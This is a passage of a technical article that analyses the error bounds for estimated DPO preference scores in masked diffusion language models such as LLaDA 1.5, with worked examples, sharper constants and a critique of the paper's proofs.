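# Error bounds for estimated preference scores in training from human preferences

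## What a preference score is and why it must be estimated

Training from human preferences adjusts a generative model using comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for one, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like that one more probable relative to answers like the other. Many such methods reduce each comparison to a single number, the preference score, which measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the rejected one. A loss function turns the score into a penalty, and the gradient of that penalty updates the model.

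For ordinary language models, developers can calculate the score directly from the model's output probabilities. Some newer kinds of model make an exact calculation impossible or require far too much computation, so developers estimate the score from random samples. Noise in the estimate causes errors in the loss and its gradient. Error bounds for estimated preference scores are inequalities that put upper limits on these errors, usually in terms of the variance of the estimate.

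### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each item of training data consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the 350,000 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter language model of the same name. The prompt asks whether the model considers itself intelligent and tells it to answer with one of three numbered statements, in capitals. The preferred answer is "I AGREE THAT I AM INTELLIGENT". The rejected answer gives the same statement in ordinary capitalization, with its number in front.

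To get from such pairs to a loss one needs a rule that links quality to choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives every answer a number r, its reward, and sets

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. A reward difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

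The older recipe has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, which brings estimation problems of its own, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model (the policy) towards high reward. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a frozen starting copy, the reference model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the argument starts from the policy that maximises reward minus penalty. That policy has a closed form,

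π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt and so drops out of the reward difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy in training π_θ in place of π*, yields

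s = β · { log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) }, loss = −log σ(s).

The number s is the preference score. The link function turns this score into a loss or a weight. In DPO, the link function is the log-sigmoid.

For the pair above, suppose the reference model assigns the preferred answer a log-likelihood of −14 and the policy assigns it −12, a gain of 2. For the rejected answer, the reference model assigns −8 and the policy −9, a loss of 1. With β = 0.2, as in LLaDA 1.5, s = 0.2 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.6, the implied probability of the right preference is σ(0.6) = 0.65, and the training loss is 0.44. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so s is 0 and the training loss is log 2, or 0.69. The score in the example is positive even though the policy still assigns the rejected answer a higher likelihood (−9 against −12), because the score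 measures the policy's change from the reference model, not its raw ranking of the answers.

### Why a masked diffusion model has no cheap exact score

The score s is computed from four log-likelihoods, one for each combination of answer and model. An autoregressive language model, the common kind, generates an answer from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A single pass of the network over the finished answer gives all these probabilities, and the sum of their logarithms is the exact log-likelihood. For these models, s can therefore be computed exactly.

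LLaDA 1.5 is a masked diffusion model. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models work. Generation starts from a row of mask tokens, and the network fills them in over several steps. Training takes a complete text, draws a noise level t between 0 and 1, and replaces each token independently with a mask with probability t. The network learns to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones.

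The same answer can now be generated in many ways, which makes its probability hard to compute. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability as a sum over all the orders in which the positions could have been filled, including orders that fill several at once. An answer of L tokens has more than L! such orders, or over 3.6 million for ten tokens, and each order needs its own passes through the network because the context differs each time.

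These likelihoods are not always intractable, because the sum can sometimes be avoided. Most large masked diffusion models choose which positions to fill next by a fixed rule, such as taking the network's most confident predictions. Turok and colleagues point out that such a rule leaves only one possible order for any given text, so the likelihood under that rule is a single term that can be computed exactly by replaying the generation. This takes one network pass per step, so a 500-token answer filled in one token at a time needs 500 sequential passes. Turok and colleagues recommend the method for final evaluations of long texts but not for monitoring training. Preference training needs likelihoods for every pair in every batch, so it mostly uses a substitute that takes less computation.

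That stand-in is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Zhu and colleagues define it, for a model π and an answer y, as

B_π(y) = E_t E_mask { (1/t) · Σ log p(y_i | y_t, x) } ≤ log π(y | x).

Here y_t is the answer after masking at level t, the sum runs over the masked positions i, and p is the probability that the network gives to the true token at each position. The outer average is over noise levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the inner average is over the random maskings at each level. The factor 1/t is needed because, on average, only a fraction t of the tokens contributes at level t.

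The ELBO is below the true log-likelihood because it is an average of logarithms, while the log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average. Suppose the network gives a two-token answer probability 0.20 if the first token is generated first and 0.08 if the second is. If both orders are equally likely, the answer has probability 0.14, whose logarithm is −1.97. The ELBO is the mean of log 0.20 and log 0.08, which is −2.07. Turok and colleagues prove that the two values are equal only if every order gives the answer the same probability.

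Even the ELBO is too expensive to compute in full, since it averages over every noise level and every masking. So Zhu and colleagues draw n_t noise levels at random, draw n_y maskings at each of them, evaluate the expression in braces for all n = n_t × n_y noised copies, and take the mean:

B̂_π(y) = (1/n) · Σ_j Σ_k ℓ_π(t_j, y_jk),

with ℓ_π for the expression in braces and y_jk for the k-th masking at level t_j. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and n is its sampling budget. Its average over repeated draws equals the ELBO exactly. Single draws can lie far from it. Take a ten-token answer at t = 0.4: if the masks fall on four tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −2.4, the estimate is −6.0, and if they fall on three easy tokens with a total of −0.3, it is −0.75. Some of this scatter comes from the varying number of masks. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an equivalent form in their experiments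 that draws a whole number l between 1 and L, masks exactly l tokens, and replaces 1/t by L/l. It has the same average and typically a lower variance.

### The estimated score and its curved loss

With ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods the preference score becomes

s = β · { B_θ(y_w) − B_ref(y_w) − B_θ(y_l) + B_ref(y_l) },

and the score estimator ŝ is the same expression with the four Monte Carlo estimates put in. At the default budget of LLaDA 1.5, n = 8, one pair thus takes 32 evaluations of noised copies, where an autoregressive model needs four passes.

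The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the quantity it estimates. Its variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has a bias of 20 grams and no variance, while one that reads 10 grams too high half the time and 10 grams too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 100 square grams. Like the second scale, ŝ is unbiased, because each of the four estimates is right on average and ŝ only adds and subtracts them. Most of the bounds depend on V, the variance of ŝ for a fixed pair of answers.

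The loss, however, is a curved function of the score, and a curve does not respect averages. Jensen's inequality covers this case: for a function that curves upwards, as −log σ does, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. In one line,

E{ −log σ(ŝ) } ≥ −log σ( E{ŝ} ) = −log σ(s).

An unbiased estimate of the score therefore gives a loss that is too high on average. For the pair with s = 0.6, if ŝ is either 1.6 or −0.4 with equal probability, its mean is correct and its variance is 1. The two possible losses are 0.18 and 0.91, so the mean loss is 0.55, which is 0.11 above the correct loss of 0.44. Zhu and colleagues simulated the same effect by drawing 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean zero, at ten variances from 0.1 to 1.0, and applying log σ to them. Both the bias and the variance of the result rose steadily with the variance of the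 input.

Bounding such an effect in advance requires limits on the steepness and bend of the link function. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its largest absolute slope, which limits how much the function can magnify an error in its input. For 3z it is 3, so an input error of 0.1 gives an output error of 0.3. The smoothness constant is the largest absolute second derivative, which limits how fast the slope can change. For z² it is 2, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.2. The slope of the log-sigmoid at z is 1 / (1 + e^z), which lies between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its second derivative is largest in size at z = 0, where it equals −1/4, so its smoothness constant is 1/4. Zhu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to bound the error of the loss, and both constants to bound the error of the gradient.

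### Three sources of error

The loss computed in training can differ from the ideal DPO loss for three reasons: the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the ELBO is itself estimated by Monte Carlo sampling, and each batch contains only a sample of the pairs that people might have judged.

The choice of pairs affects every preference method, including DPO on an autoregressive model. In an earlier version of *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate it from the Monte Carlo error. For a batch of m pairs, the variance of the loss splits into two parts,

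(1/m) · (variance across pairs of the mean estimated loss) + (1/m) · (mean across pairs of the Monte Carlo variance of the loss).

The left-hand part comes almost entirely from the data, though they call it wholly independent of how one estimates the score. The mean estimated loss of each pair includes the upward shift from Jensen's inequality, which depends on V, so a noisier estimator also changes this part a little. Both parts shrink as the batch grows, but the Jensen shift does not. Averaging the losses of a thousand pairs with noisy scores gives a stable result that is still too high on average. Only a better estimate for each pair reduces the shift.

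The ELBO gap is of another kind. Write g_π(y) = log π(y | x) − B_π(y) for the amount by which the ELBO falls short; it is never negative. The score with true log-likelihoods then differs from the ELBO-based score s by

s_exact − s = β · { ( g_θ(y_w) − g_ref(y_w) ) − ( g_θ(y_l) − g_ref(y_l) ) }.

Only the combined difference of the four gaps affects the score, so large gaps do no harm if they cancel. At the first training step, the policy and reference are the same model and the gaps cancel exactly. Later they may not. If the gaps are 4.0 (policy) and 3.5 (reference) on the preferred answer, and 2.0 and 2.1 on the rejected one, the combined difference is (4.0 − 3.5) − (2.0 − 2.1) = 0.6. With β = 0.2, the exact score is then 0.12 higher than the ELBO-based one. Because the log-sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the loss on that pair is off by at most 0.12.

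More sampling cannot remove this error. As n grows, ŝ converges to the ELBO-based score s, not to s_exact. Bounds on the Monte Carlo error cover only the distance between ŝ and s, or between the resulting losses, and do not include the four gaps. A training run could therefore satisfy every such bound and still optimise a somewhat different objective from the one DPO prescribes.

Zhu and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about the size of the gap. Where they introduce the ELBO in the 2026 paper, they write that prior work suggests the gap "can be small" for well-trained models, but a page later they write that the ELBO approximates the log-likelihood "with negligible bias". In the 2025 version, they were firmer, calling the gap negligible and saying that earlier work had demonstrated this. As evidence, both versions cite the same three general papers on diffusion models, which date from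 2015 and 2020, years before LLaDA. They report no measurement of the gap for LLaDA. They add that the symmetric form of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid help to reduce the effect. The symmetry argument, that the four gaps cancel, is sound as far as it goes, but they don't quantify what remains.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) are similarly confident. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, they call the ELBO an empirically tight surrogate, citing its use in measuring perplexity and the DPO variants that train well with it. Successful training shows that the ELBO-based objective is useful, but it is weak evidence that the ELBO is tight, because a useful objective can still be some way from the exact one.

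Turok and colleagues came closest to measuring the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood. They computed the perplexity of LLaDA-8B, the model family on which LLaDA 1.5 builds, once from the ELBO and once from the exact likelihood under a confidence-based order. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.) On the three test sets, the ELBO gave 15.29, 39.04 and 85.17, and the exact calculation gave 14.50, 36.00 and 78.91. In logarithms, the differences are 0.05 to 0.08 per token, or 5 to 8 for a text of 100 tokens. At β = 0.2, that would change the preference score by 1.0 to 1.6 if nothing cancelled, which is more than the whole score in the example above. But the ELBO refers to a model that fills positions in random order, and the exact figure to one that follows its confidence, so the differences also include the effect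 of changing the order. The gap alone may be smaller or larger.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to preferences because it compares answers with each other. Turok and colleagues had LLaDA-8B pick answers on six multiple-choice tests by likelihood. Its average accuracy was 54.3% with the ELBO at 128 samples per answer, 56.8% with exact likelihoods in confidence order, and 58.5% with exact likelihoods from left to right. The same caveat about order applies, but the ELBO's error evidently differs between answers to the same question, so it can't be relied on to cancel between y_w and y_l. Most of the cancellation has to come from subtracting the reference model's estimate for the same answer. Neither group measured how well that works once the policy has moved away from its starting point.

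## LLaDA 1.5: how score variance bounds the error of the loss

Whatever the size of the ELBO gap, sampling adds an error of its own, because training computes the loss from the noisy score ŝ and not from the ELBO-based score s. Zhu and colleagues limit this error with two inequalities, which they call Theorem 1 in the 2026 version of the paper. Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss at score z. For any fixed pair of answers, with E and Var running over the random noise levels and maskings,

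E| ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) | ≤ √V and Var ℓ(ŝ) ≤ 4V.

The first inequality limits how far the computed loss is from the correct one on average, and the second limits its variance. If V is 0.25, the loss is off by at most 0.5 on average, and its variance is at most 1. The size of the network, the length of the answers and the number of noised copies affect these bounds only by changing V. The paper's method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), therefore aims only to reduce V.

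The left side of the first inequality is strictly the mean absolute error, though Zhu and colleagues call it the bias. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the bias but not in the mean absolute error. The inequality therefore bounds the bias too, but the bias can be much smaller than the mean absolute error.

### The proof, and where the 4 comes from

The proof needs two facts: the log-sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ŝ is unbiased. Because of the first, an error in the score cannot grow on its way through the loss. Every single draw therefore satisfies

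| ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) | ≤ | ŝ − s |,

and the same holds for the averages of both sides. What remains is to compare E|ŝ − s| with V. The mean size of an error never exceeds the square root of its mean square, which is Jensen's inequality applied to the square root. (For errors of size 1 and 3 in equal number, the mean size is 2 and the root mean square is 2.24.) Since ŝ is unbiased, its mean squared distance from s is exactly V, and the bound √V follows.

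For the second inequality, let a = ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) be the error of the loss in one draw. Its average E a is the bias. The variance of the loss is the mean squared distance of ℓ(ŝ) from its own average, and Zhu and colleagues split that distance by a detour through the correct loss ℓ(s):

ℓ(ŝ) − E ℓ(ŝ) = { ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) } + { ℓ(s) − E ℓ(ŝ) } = a − E a.

They then use the general rule (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q², with p = a and q = −E a, to get

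Var ℓ(ŝ) ≤ 2 E a² + 2 (E a)².

By Jensen's inequality, a squared average is never larger than the average of the squares, so (E a)² ≤ E a², and the right side is at most 4 E a². The Lipschitz constant gives a² ≤ (ŝ − s)² in every draw, so E a² ≤ V and the bound is 4V. The factor of 4 is the sum of the two coefficients in (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q², which is used once.

### The paper's own analysis of tightness

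An upper bound can be true and still tell little, if the real error lies far below it. Zhu and colleagues examine this in an appendix, where they replace the loss curve by its tangent at s, a first-order Taylor expansion. The tangent multiplies every score error by the same factor in absolute value, the slope of the log-sigmoid at s, which is w = 1 / (1 + e^s). This gives

E| ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) | ≈ w · E| ŝ − s | and Var ℓ(ŝ) ≈ w² · V.

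To tie the first expression to √V they also need a lower limit on E|ŝ − s|, because an estimator with rare but huge errors can combine a large variance with a small mean error. They obtain the limit from the Paley-Zygmund inequality, which says how probable it must be that a non-negative random quantity reaches a given fraction of its mean. The result is

E| ŝ − s | ≥ (0.286 / κ) · √V.

Here κ is the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the error divided by V², which measures how much of the variance comes from outliers. For a normal distribution κ is 3, so the bound guarantees a mean absolute error of at least 0.095 √V, while the actual value is 0.80 √V. The constant is crude, but the bound still shows that for a given κ the mean absolute error can't shrink faster than √V.

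Zhu and colleagues regard finite kurtosis κ as a very mild condition, because a network's estimates are bounded in practice. I agree, but κ can still be large. Suppose ŝ equals s in 99% of draws and is off by +10 or −10 in the rest, equally often. Then V is 1, κ is 100, and the mean absolute error is 0.1, a tenth of √V.

The approximation for the variance shows that the factor of 4 is too large, at least for small V. Zhu and colleagues observe only that w lies between 0 and 1, but this means that w² is below 1, so 4V is at least four times the approximate loss variance. At s = 0, where training starts, w² is 1/4 and 4V is 16 times the approximate loss variance. At s = 3, which corresponds to a 95% implied probability of the right preference, w² is 0.0022 and the ratio is about 1,800.

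The analysis has two limitations. First, the tangent approximates the curve well only while ŝ stays near s, since w falls from 0.73 at a score of −1 to 0.27 at a score of 1. Zhu and colleagues measured a V of 44 with one noised copy per answer, which gives a typical error of 6.6, far outside the range in which the tangent is accurate. Second, the analysis shows that the mean absolute error scales with √V, but it cannot show the same for the bias. On a straight line, the errors of an unbiased ŝ cancel exactly, so the loss has no bias to first order. The bias comes from the curvature, which a first-order expansion leaves out.

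### Sharper constants

Neither version of the paper goes further than this, but elementary algebra and calculus yield three improvements.

The first replaces the 4 by 1. There is no need for the rule (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q², because one can simply work out the square of a − E a:

Var ℓ(ŝ) = E a² − 2 (E a)² + (E a)² = E a² − (E a)² ≤ E a² ≤ V.

The general rule has to allow for a positive cross term, but here the cross term is negative. Equivalently, a random quantity's mean squared distance from a fixed point is smallest when that point is its mean. The variance of the estimated loss is therefore at most its mean squared distance from the correct loss ℓ(s), which the Lipschitz constant bounds by V.

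The same line contains a little more. Since E a is the bias, it gives

(bias)² + Var ℓ(ŝ) ≤ V,

so that bias and variance draw on one allowance and cannot both reach their limits at once. No constant below 1 would do for every s. When s is very negative, the loss is almost a straight line of slope −1, and the variance of the score passes through it nearly undiminished.

The second improvement concerns the bias. It is never negative, by Jensen's inequality for a curve that bends upwards. For an upper limit, recall that the smoothness constant of the log-sigmoid is 1/4. A curve whose second derivative never exceeds 1/4 stays below its tangent plus one-eighth of the squared distance:

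ℓ(ŝ) ≤ ℓ(s) + ℓ′(s) · (ŝ − s) + (1/8) · (ŝ − s)².

On averaging, the middle term vanishes because ŝ is unbiased, and the last becomes V/8. So the bias is at most V/8.

This is much smaller than √V when V is small and larger than √V when V exceeds 64. For noisy scores a different argument works better. The loss splits into a straight line and a symmetric curve,

ℓ(z) = −z/2 + h(z), where h(z) = log( e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) ).

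The straight line adds nothing to the bias, again because ŝ is unbiased. The slope of h lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 where that of the full loss is 1. The proof of the paper's first inequality, applied to h alone, then gives a bias of at most √V/2. Both limits hold for every V:

0 ≤ bias ≤ the smaller of V/8 and √V/2.

The two bounds cross at V = 16, where each equals 2. Below that point, V/8 is tighter. Halving V lowers V/8 by half but √V by only 29%, so the square-root bound makes the benefit of a better estimator look modest. At V = 0.01, the paper's limit on the bias is 0.1, while V/8 is 0.00125.

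### An example that can be solved exactly

Before training, every pair has the score s = 0. Suppose an estimator gives +√V or −√V with equal probability, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is V. At V = 1 the two possible losses are 0.313 and 1.313, while the correct loss is 0.693. Their mean is 0.813, so the bias is 0.120. In general the bias is log cosh(√V/2), where cosh(u) = (e^u + e^(−u))/2. The two losses always differ by √V, so their variance is V/4.

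| V | Exact bias | V/8 | √V/2 | √V (Theorem 1) | Exact loss variance | 4V (Theorem 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 1.325 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 64 |
| 44 | 2.62 | 5.50 | 3.32 | 6.63 | 11 | 176 |

The bias is close to V/8 for small V and to √V/2 − log 2 for large V. The constants 1/8 and 1/2 therefore cannot be reduced in a bound that holds for all scores and all unbiased estimators. The paper's √V bound is 16 times the bias in the first row and 2.5 times the bias in the last.

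In this example, the mean absolute error is exactly √V/2, and it approaches √V as s becomes very negative. The first inequality is therefore as tight as possible for the mean absolute error and is loose only as a bound on the bias.

The example's score, s = 0, is also the one at which the bias is largest for small V. To second order, the bias is about σ(s) · σ(−s) · V/2, which is V/8 at s = 0, 0.114 V at s = 0.6 and only 0.023 V at s = 3. Noise of the same size therefore distorts the loss most on pairs with scores near zero, where the model has no clear preference between the two responses.

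### The Gaussian toy experiment

Zhu and colleagues offer their simulation, in which normally distributed scores with mean 0 pass through the log-sigmoid, as an illustration of the theorem.

LLaDA 1.5 reports that the trends in the bias and variance curves "align well with Theorem 1". They do, but this is an easy test to pass, because almost any increasing curve that stayed below the bounds would pass it. The simulation also measures the true bias, not the mean absolute error in the theorem.

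Numerical integration gives the exact values for this set-up. The bias is 0.012 at variance 0.1 and 0.113 at variance 1.0. It grows about ninefold while the variance grows tenfold and √V grows only about threefold. The bias therefore follows V/8 (0.0125 and 0.125), not √V (0.32 and 1.00). The variance of the loss rises from 0.025 to 0.27, which is about one-fifteenth of 4V in both cases. The simulation is rough at variance 0.1 because, with 1,000 independent draws, chance moves the average by about 0.005, compared with a bias of 0.012.

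The experiment covers variances only up to 1.0, which is the V that Zhu and colleagues measured for their final configuration. Every other configuration they tried had a higher V. The experiment is therefore informative about the regime that VRPO reaches, where the bias is roughly proportional to V, but it doesn't cover the noisier regime that VRPO is meant to move training out of.

### From one pair to a batch

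Training averages the loss over a batch of m pairs, and the 2025 version of the theorem applies to this average. By the law of total variance, the variance of the batch loss splits into the two parts described earlier, one from the choice of pairs and one from Monte Carlo sampling. The Monte Carlo part shrinks as 1/m only if noise levels and maskings are drawn independently for each pair, an assumption that Zhu and colleagues state explicitly. If training reused one set of noise levels for the whole batch, the errors of different pairs would tend to rise and fall together, and a larger batch would remove less of the noise.

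The bias of the batch loss is E_pairs( E ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s) ), where E_pairs is the average over all pairs, and it does not depend on m. The paper's lemma has log σ instead of −log σ, which gives the bias the wrong sign. This does not affect the bound, because the proof takes absolute values in its first line. Averaged over pairs, the theorem bounds the bias by E_pairs(√V) and the Monte Carlo variance of a single loss by 4 E_pairs(V). With the sharper constants, these bounds become E_pairs(V)/8 and E_pairs(V).

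Averaging over a larger batch reduces the Monte Carlo error but not the bias. LLaDA 1.5 trained with batches of 64. If all 64 pairs behaved as in the two-point example at V = 1, the Monte Carlo part of the batch loss would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/64) = 0.06, half the bias of 0.12. The bias would be the larger of the two in any batch of 18 or more pairs. At V = 44 it would be larger from two pairs upwards. In a batch of 64, the standard deviation would then be 0.41 and the bias 2.62, so a smooth loss curve is no evidence that the loss is right.

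The part of the variance that comes from the choice of pairs also depends on V, through the bias of each pair's loss, although Zhu and colleagues call it independent of the estimator. The size of this effect depends on how unequal the biases are, since adding the same amount to every pair's loss leaves the variance between pairs unchanged. Suppose half of the pairs have s = 0 and half have s = 3, and every estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct losses are 0.693 and 0.049, with a variance between pairs of 0.104. The mean noisy losses are 0.813 and 0.073, with a variance of 0.137, which is about a third higher.

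### Why a smaller bound need not mean a smaller error

On the project page for LLaDA 1.5, Zhu and colleagues sum up the theorem by noting that the variance of the score estimator bounds both bias and variance, and conclude that "reducing this variance improves overall optimization." This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the bounds alone, because an error that is at most 4 can still be smaller than one that is at most 1.

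This can happen with the log-sigmoid itself. Suppose we have two unbiased estimators of s = 0. Estimator A gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, as before. Estimator B gives −0.2 in 98% of draws and 9.8 in the other 2%.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Score variance V | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Bias of the loss | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Mean absolute error of the loss | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.25 | 0.012 |

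B has almost twice the score variance but less error in the loss on every measure. Nearly all of its variance comes from rare, very high scores, where the loss is almost flat (it changes by less than 0.01 between scores of 5 and 9.8). V also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size, while the loss penalises underestimates far more.

Lower variance can come with larger bias only if the error distribution changes in shape, not just in width. If two estimators have errors of the same shape, the one with the smaller errors cannot have the larger bias. For a random error Z with mean zero and a scale c, E ℓ(s + cZ) is a convex function of c with slope zero at c = 0, so it never falls as c grows. Averaging more independent samples also lowers the bias or leaves it unchanged. We can therefore infer lower bias from lower variance when the sampling budget increases, although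 the theorem does not establish this.

Two further parts of VRPO come with no such guarantee. One spreads a fixed budget over more noise levels, and the other uses the same noise levels and maskings for the policy and the reference model. Both lower V under the conditions that Zhu and colleagues set out, but both may also change the shape of the error distribution, so whether they improve the loss has to be measured. Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of the loss and found that it decreased along with V across all six of their configurations. They did not measure the bias of the loss. They call biases "difficult to measure in practice" and refer to the toy experiment instead, so the evidence that VRPO reduced the bias in LLaDA 1.5 itself is indirect.

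There is also the question of what a biased loss does to training. An equal upward shift for all settings of the model's parameters would be harmless, since the same settings would still give the lowest loss. The actual shift isn't equal. For small V the mean noisy loss is close to

ℓ(s) + σ(s) · σ(−s) · V / 2,

and both s and V change as the parameters change. A model trained on this loss can lower it by preferring the right answer more strongly, but also by making its own likelihood estimates less variable, which nobody asked for. How strongly the second effect pulls on the parameters depends on the gradient, and so on how V itself responds to an update. Theorem 1 puts no limit on that: two losses can lie close together at every point and still have very different slopes.

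## LLaDA 1.5: how score variance bounds the error of the gradient

A training step depends on the slope of the loss and not on its value. For an estimated score, the chain rule gives the gradient of the DPO loss as −σ(−ŝ) · ∇ŝ, where ∇ŝ is the gradient of the estimated score with respect to the model's parameters. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, so each pair contributes the step

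û = σ(−ŝ) · ∇ŝ, where an exact score would give u = σ(−s) · ∇s.

The factor σ(−s) is a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong preference, which is 0.5 when s = 0 and about 0.05 when s = 3. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model doesn't yet rank correctly. The other factor, ∇s, sets the direction of the step. Sampling noise affects both factors, and their errors can be correlated because both use the same noised copies.

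In the earlier example, a pair with s = 0.6 has an estimate of 1.6 or −0.4 with equal probability. If the estimated derivative of the score with respect to one parameter is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, and the correct derivative is 4, then the derivative is also right on average. The weights are 0.168 and 0.599, and the correct weight is 0.354. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives steps of 0.50 and 2.99, with a mean of 1.75, while the correct step is 1.42. The average step is too large by 0.33, although the estimates of both the score and its derivative are right on average.

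### The two bounds

Zhu and colleagues limit these errors in an appendix, in what they call Theorem 4. Write W for the variance of ∇ŝ, summed over all parameters, and C for an upper limit on the length of the vector ∇ŝ. Then

E‖ û − u ‖ ≤ (C/4) · √V + √W and Var û ≤ (C²/8) · V + W,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and Var û is again a sum over all parameters. In the example V is 1, W is 1 and C is 5, so the bounds are 2.25 and 4.13. The actual values are 1.24 and 1.55.

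The proof of the first bound changes one factor at a time:

û − u = { σ(−ŝ) − σ(−s) } · ∇ŝ + σ(−s) · { ∇ŝ − ∇s }.

The weight is the slope of the log-sigmoid, whose smoothness constant is 1/4, so an error in the score changes the weight by at most a quarter of that error. The first term multiplies this change by a vector of length at most C, so its mean length is at most (C/4) · E|ŝ − s|, which is at most (C/4)√V. In the second term, the weight is below 1, so the mean length is at most that of ∇ŝ − ∇s, which is at most √W by Jensen's inequality.

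Replacing the weight in the second term by 1 loosens the bound considerably. Keeping the weight makes the term σ(−s) · √W, which is half of √W for a pair with s = 0 and about a twentieth of √W for a pair with s = 3.

The bounds for the loss needed only V. Here there are two variances, and they can behave quite differently.

### How large is C?

The constant C comes from an assumption. Zhu and colleagues suppose that the gradient of the expression inside the ELBO average, computed for a single noised copy, never has a length above some number M, whatever the parameters, the answer and the noise level. An average over n copies cannot then be longer than M either. The score contains the policy's ELBO estimate for two answers, each multiplied by β, and so

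C = 2βM.

With β = 0.2, C is 0.4 M. A larger sampling budget lowers V and W but leaves C where it is.

Zhu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in practice, and the 2026 version calls it mild, but they give no value for M or C. Whether a finite M exists depends on the form of the ELBO. Strictly speaking, no finite M exists for the form with the factor 1/t, because a single masked token is multiplied by 1,000 at a noise level of 0.001, and the level can be lower still. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues use a form that masks exactly l of L tokens and multiplies by L/l. If no token's log-probability has a gradient longer than G, the l masked tokens together contribute at most l · G, which becomes L · G after multiplying by L/l. M is therefore finite for a given G, but its guaranteed limit grows with the length of the answer. For an answer of 500 tokens and an illustrative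 G of 1, C could be as large as 200.

G has no limit over all possible parameter settings, because larger weights can produce larger gradients. The assumption makes sense only for the settings that training visits.

Dividing the score by the number of tokens removes the dependence on length. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the difference between policy and reference for a whole answer, using the same masks for both models, and then divides by the answer's length. The factor L cancels, so the gradient for one copy has norm at most G. This changes the objective, because a long answer and a short one with the same gain per token now count equally.

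The measurements for LLaDA 1.5 give a rough lower limit on C. No step is longer than C, so the variance of the step cannot exceed C². The largest gradient variance in the paper is 16.43, from one layer of the network. If that figure is a sum over the layer's parameters, as in the theorem, C is at least 4 and may be far higher.

The bound on the mean error can still be useful when C is large, because the steps themselves can be as long as C. The size of V matters more. Two weights can never differ by more than 1, so the first term of the error is below C for any amount of noise, and (C/4)√V is a tighter bound only while V is below 16.

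### The missing cross terms

To bound the variance, Zhu and colleagues write the deviation of û from its own mean as a sum of three vectors:

- a = { σ(−ŝ) − σ(−s) } · ∇ŝ, the error from the weight,
- b = σ(−s) · { ∇ŝ − ∇s }, the error from the score's gradient,
- c = u − E û, the bias with its sign reversed.

LLaDA 1.5 then states that the mean square of a + b + c is at most the sum of the mean squares of a, b and c. The terms for a and c contribute C²V/16 each, for a total of C²V/8, and the term for b contributes W.

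The proof omits the cross terms in the square of the sum. Omitting two of the three is harmless. The cross term of b and c averages to zero because b has mean zero, and that of a and c is negative because c is minus the mean of a. But the third, 2 E(a · b), is positive when the draws that give a pair too much weight also give it too long a gradient, as in the example above. There the three mean squares are 0.90, 0.13 and 0.11, which add up to 1.14, while the actual variance is 1.55. The inequality in the proof therefore does not hold in general. The 2025 version by Zhu and colleagues contains the same step, and the 2026 version does not correct it.

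One repair takes two lines. As with the loss, we can measure the spread from the correct value, here u, and drop c altogether. The rule (p + q)² ≤ 2p² + 2q² then gives

Var û ≤ 2 E‖a‖² + 2 E‖b‖² ≤ (C²/8) · V + 2W.

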